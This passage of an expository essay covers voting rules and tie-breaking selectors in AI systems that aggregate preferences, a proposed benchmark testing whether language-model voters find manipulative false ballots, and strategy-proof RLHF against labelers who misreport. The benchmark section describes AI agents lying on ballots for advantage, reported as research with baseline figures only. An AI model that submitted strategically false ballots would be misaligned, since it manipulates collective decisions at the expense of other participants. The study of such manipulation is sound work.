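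If n people rank m answers at random, the probability that nobody ranks a given answer first is (1 − 1/m)ⁿ. The first-choices rule therefore permits m(1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ) answers on average. With three people and three answers, the Condorcet rule usually permits a single answer, because only 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle. With 1,000 answers, there is rarely a Condorcet winner, so the rule usually permits every answer.

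More participants make plurality more decisive and the first-choices rule less so. With 1,000 people and three answers, plurality ties in about 2 per cent of cases, while the first-choices rule almost certainly permits all three answers. With 1,000 people and 1,000 answers, the first-choices rule permits about 632 of them on average.

Real people's rankings agree more than random ones do, which reduces these numbers. If each of 1,000 people has a 90 per cent chance of putting the same draft first and otherwise picks at random from the other 999 drafts, the first-choices rule still permits about 96. In a group of 1,297, the size of Kim and colleagues' film study, an answer that only 1 per cent of people like best has about two chances in a million of being left out of the permitted set.

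Simulations by Aziz and colleagues showed that Borda's rule rarely needs a selector. In an ordinary election with a few candidates and thousands of voters, the tie-break hardly matters. But the familiar rules that make ties rare also fail Kelly's test, so an election that uses one of them loses the set-level guarantee.

An AI system may have few evaluators and many possible outputs. For example, one group in the Habermas Machine experiments had about five people, and the system can draft 32 statements. If five people ranked these at random, the first-choices rule would permit 4.7 statements on average and the Pareto rule about 20. The system uses a more decisive voting method, but a developer who replaced it with either rule would leave much of the decision to the selector.

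With thousands of outputs, people will also be indifferent between many pairs of them, so the theorems about indifference become relevant. Some of these ties are harmless. If a permitted set contains 100 light rewordings of the same reply, it may matter little which one the selector returns. In the running example, however, the choice between a and c is worth 1 to person 1.

A large set can also make each lie less valuable. Suppose the first-choices rule permits s answers under honest reporting and a uniform pick chooses among them. Someone whose favorite another person also ranks first can add an answer b without removing anything. The gain is

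(value of b − average value of the honest set) / (s + 1).

In the running example, the gain is (0.9 − 0.5)/3, or 0.133. If the honest set had 632 answers with the same average value, the gain would be only about 0.0006. A large set can lose this protection if the model's choices are predictable. If adding b left the relative odds of the other answers unchanged, and the model then picked b half the time, the gain would be 0.2 however many answers the set contained.

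### Whether language models find the lies

Language models may also be the participants, as in Habermolt, where an agent ranks statements on each person's behalf. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that tests whether such voters can find a false ballot that benefits them. Each test election has five voters and three to five answers, and uses plurality, Borda's rule, approval voting, instant-runoff voting (STV with a single winner) or Copeland's rule. The model is given its assigned ranking, the other four ballots, the rule and a fixed order for breaking ties.

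A program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved answers, and records which ballots improve the result and which are best. The benchmark has 600 elections, and lying can improve the result in exactly half of them. The plan is to test four model configurations at temperature zero with four prompts each, giving 9,600 responses.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues publish the design and some baselines but no language model's results. Their figures therefore show what chance would produce, not how models behave:

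| Voter | Found a useful lie when one existed | Submitted a false ballot when none could help |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% |
| Picks any valid ballot at random | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Checks every ballot | 100% | 0% |

The rate of mistaken lies counts every ballot that differs from the honest one, even if the difference cannot affect the result. Under plurality with five answers, 23 of the 119 false rankings keep the voter's true first choice on top and so never change the result. A model that shuffled only its lower choices would look as if it had tried to manipulate the vote.

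The prompts also limit what the benchmark can show about motives. Two instruct the model to get the best result it can, one instructs it to vote according to its true ranking, and one reminds it that honest voting is important. None gives the model only a ranking and lets it decide whether to lie. Success under the first two would show that a model can manipulate a vote, but not that it would do so without that instruction.

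Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit that trained more than 100,000 smaller neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods, often with limited information about the other ballots. Borda's rule was comparatively easy for them to learn to manipulate, and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard. In the benchmark, however, when a useful lie exists, a random ballot succeeds 12.8 per cent of the time under Borda's rule and 29.9 per cent under instant-runoff voting. The number of ballots that would work is therefore a poor guide to how easily a voter can learn to find one.

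The benchmark includes a selector, since the voter must account for the tie-break to predict the winner, but the tie-break order is always fixed and known. To learn whether an unknown selector discourages lying, researchers would have to give models the same ballots under a known order, a hidden order and a lottery, and compare how often they lied.

To run that test with lotteries, the benchmark would have to assign the voters utilities as well as rankings. Its current scoring values an answer only by its place in the ranking, so three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0. In the running example with a uniform pick, person 1 then averages 1 whether they report honestly or put b first. The lie appears to gain nothing because the scoring ignores how much person 1 likes b.

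### Labelers who try to change the model

The labelers who compare responses for RLHF could also misreport. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the training methods that learn from these comparisons implicitly act as voting rules, most notably Borda's rule. Since Borda's rule rarely ties, labelers would mostly gain by changing the scores, not by exploiting a selector.

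*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how labelers can misreport their preferences. In its model, each response has measurable features, and each labeler gives every feature a weight. A labeler can answer the comparisons as if their weights were different. The system estimates everyone's weights from these answers and chooses the policy with the highest total value.

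Suppose labeler 1 cares only about warmth and labeler 2 only about detail. Response a has 0.5 of each, while response b has 0.75 of warmth and no detail. If both labelers are honest, a has a total value of 1 and b has 0.75, so the system chooses a. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike detail as much as labeler 2 likes it, their reports about detail cancel out. The totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, so the system chooses b. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

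Such a lie can harm the other labelers much more than it helps the liar. In another of their examples, with numbers added here, response a is worth almost 1 to the other labelers in total and nothing to labeler 1. Response b is worth 0.01 to labeler 1 and nothing to anyone else, but it scores highly on a feature that nobody cares about. Labeler 1 can make the system choose b by pretending to care strongly about that feature. Labeler 1 then gains 0.01, while the others lose almost 1 in total.

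Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategy-proof method, which prevents all such lies, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labelers. Such a method can miss a good compromise, much as in the earlier case of a random ballot. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at just under 1. Returning a randomly drawn labeler's favorite gives an average utility of about 0.1, while the compromise gives almost 1. Gibbard's theorem also allows schemes that choose between two fixed responses, but these do badly when the compromise could be any of many responses.

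They avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust the average amount of each feature independently. Their method then works as follows:

1. It estimates each labeler's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of uncertainty.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the labelers' weights.
3. It chooses the policy with the best guaranteed value across all medians that fit the uncertainty.

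The method is strategy-proof when the weights are exact. If they are estimated, a labeler may still gain a little by lying, but the upper limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The result requires each labeler's comparisons to be informative about every policy the system might choose, not only the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them.

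The proof for exact weights assumes that there is a unique best policy or that a lexicographic order breaks ties, which leaves open what another selector would do. A small example shows that the choice matters. Suppose a policy can set formality and humor anywhere from −1 to 1, and three labelers have these weights:

| | Formality | Humor |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Labeler 2 | 1 | 0 |
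| Labeler 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0 |

The method makes the policy as formal as possible but leaves the level of humor open, so a selector must choose it. Suppose the selector picks the first permitted policy on a fixed list that puts "informal and funny" first and "formal and serious" second. With honest reports, it returns the formal and serious policy, which is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 to labeler 1. If labeler 1 instead reports −0.1 for formality, the median becomes −0.1, so the policy becomes informal and the selector makes it funny. Labeler 1 then gets −0.1 + 1 = 0.9.

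A tie-break that decides humor without considering formality removes this incentive to lie. The lie would then leave humor unchanged and leave labeler 1 worse off by 0.2. A lexicographic order that compares one feature at a time decides humor this way, but a language model may not. If the model makes more jokes whenever it writes informally, it could create the same incentive even though nobody designed it to.

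Wojtowicz and colleagues also leave out this problem, because their results on strategy-proofness assume that nobody is indifferent between the two actions in any situation the model will face, so each person has a single ideal outcome. Their results and those of Kleine Buening and colleagues concern what people could gain by lying under given rules. Neither set of results measures how often real labelers lie, or whether they lie less when they know less about the selector.

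A developer can at least measure the most that a participant in a particular system could gain by misreporting. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions call this regret. In the running example, person 1's regret is 0.133 under a uniform pick and 0.9 under the known order b, c, a. Measuring regret with the deployed selector in place would test the composite rule, not only the permitted sets.

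An and Du warn that an auction can look safe only because the search for profitable lies was too weak. With three drafts, a developer can avoid this problem by trying all six rankings, as the voting benchmark does for its small elections. But a developer can't try every comment that participants might attach to their rankings, so a low measured regret there may only mean that the testers did not find the most persuasive wording.
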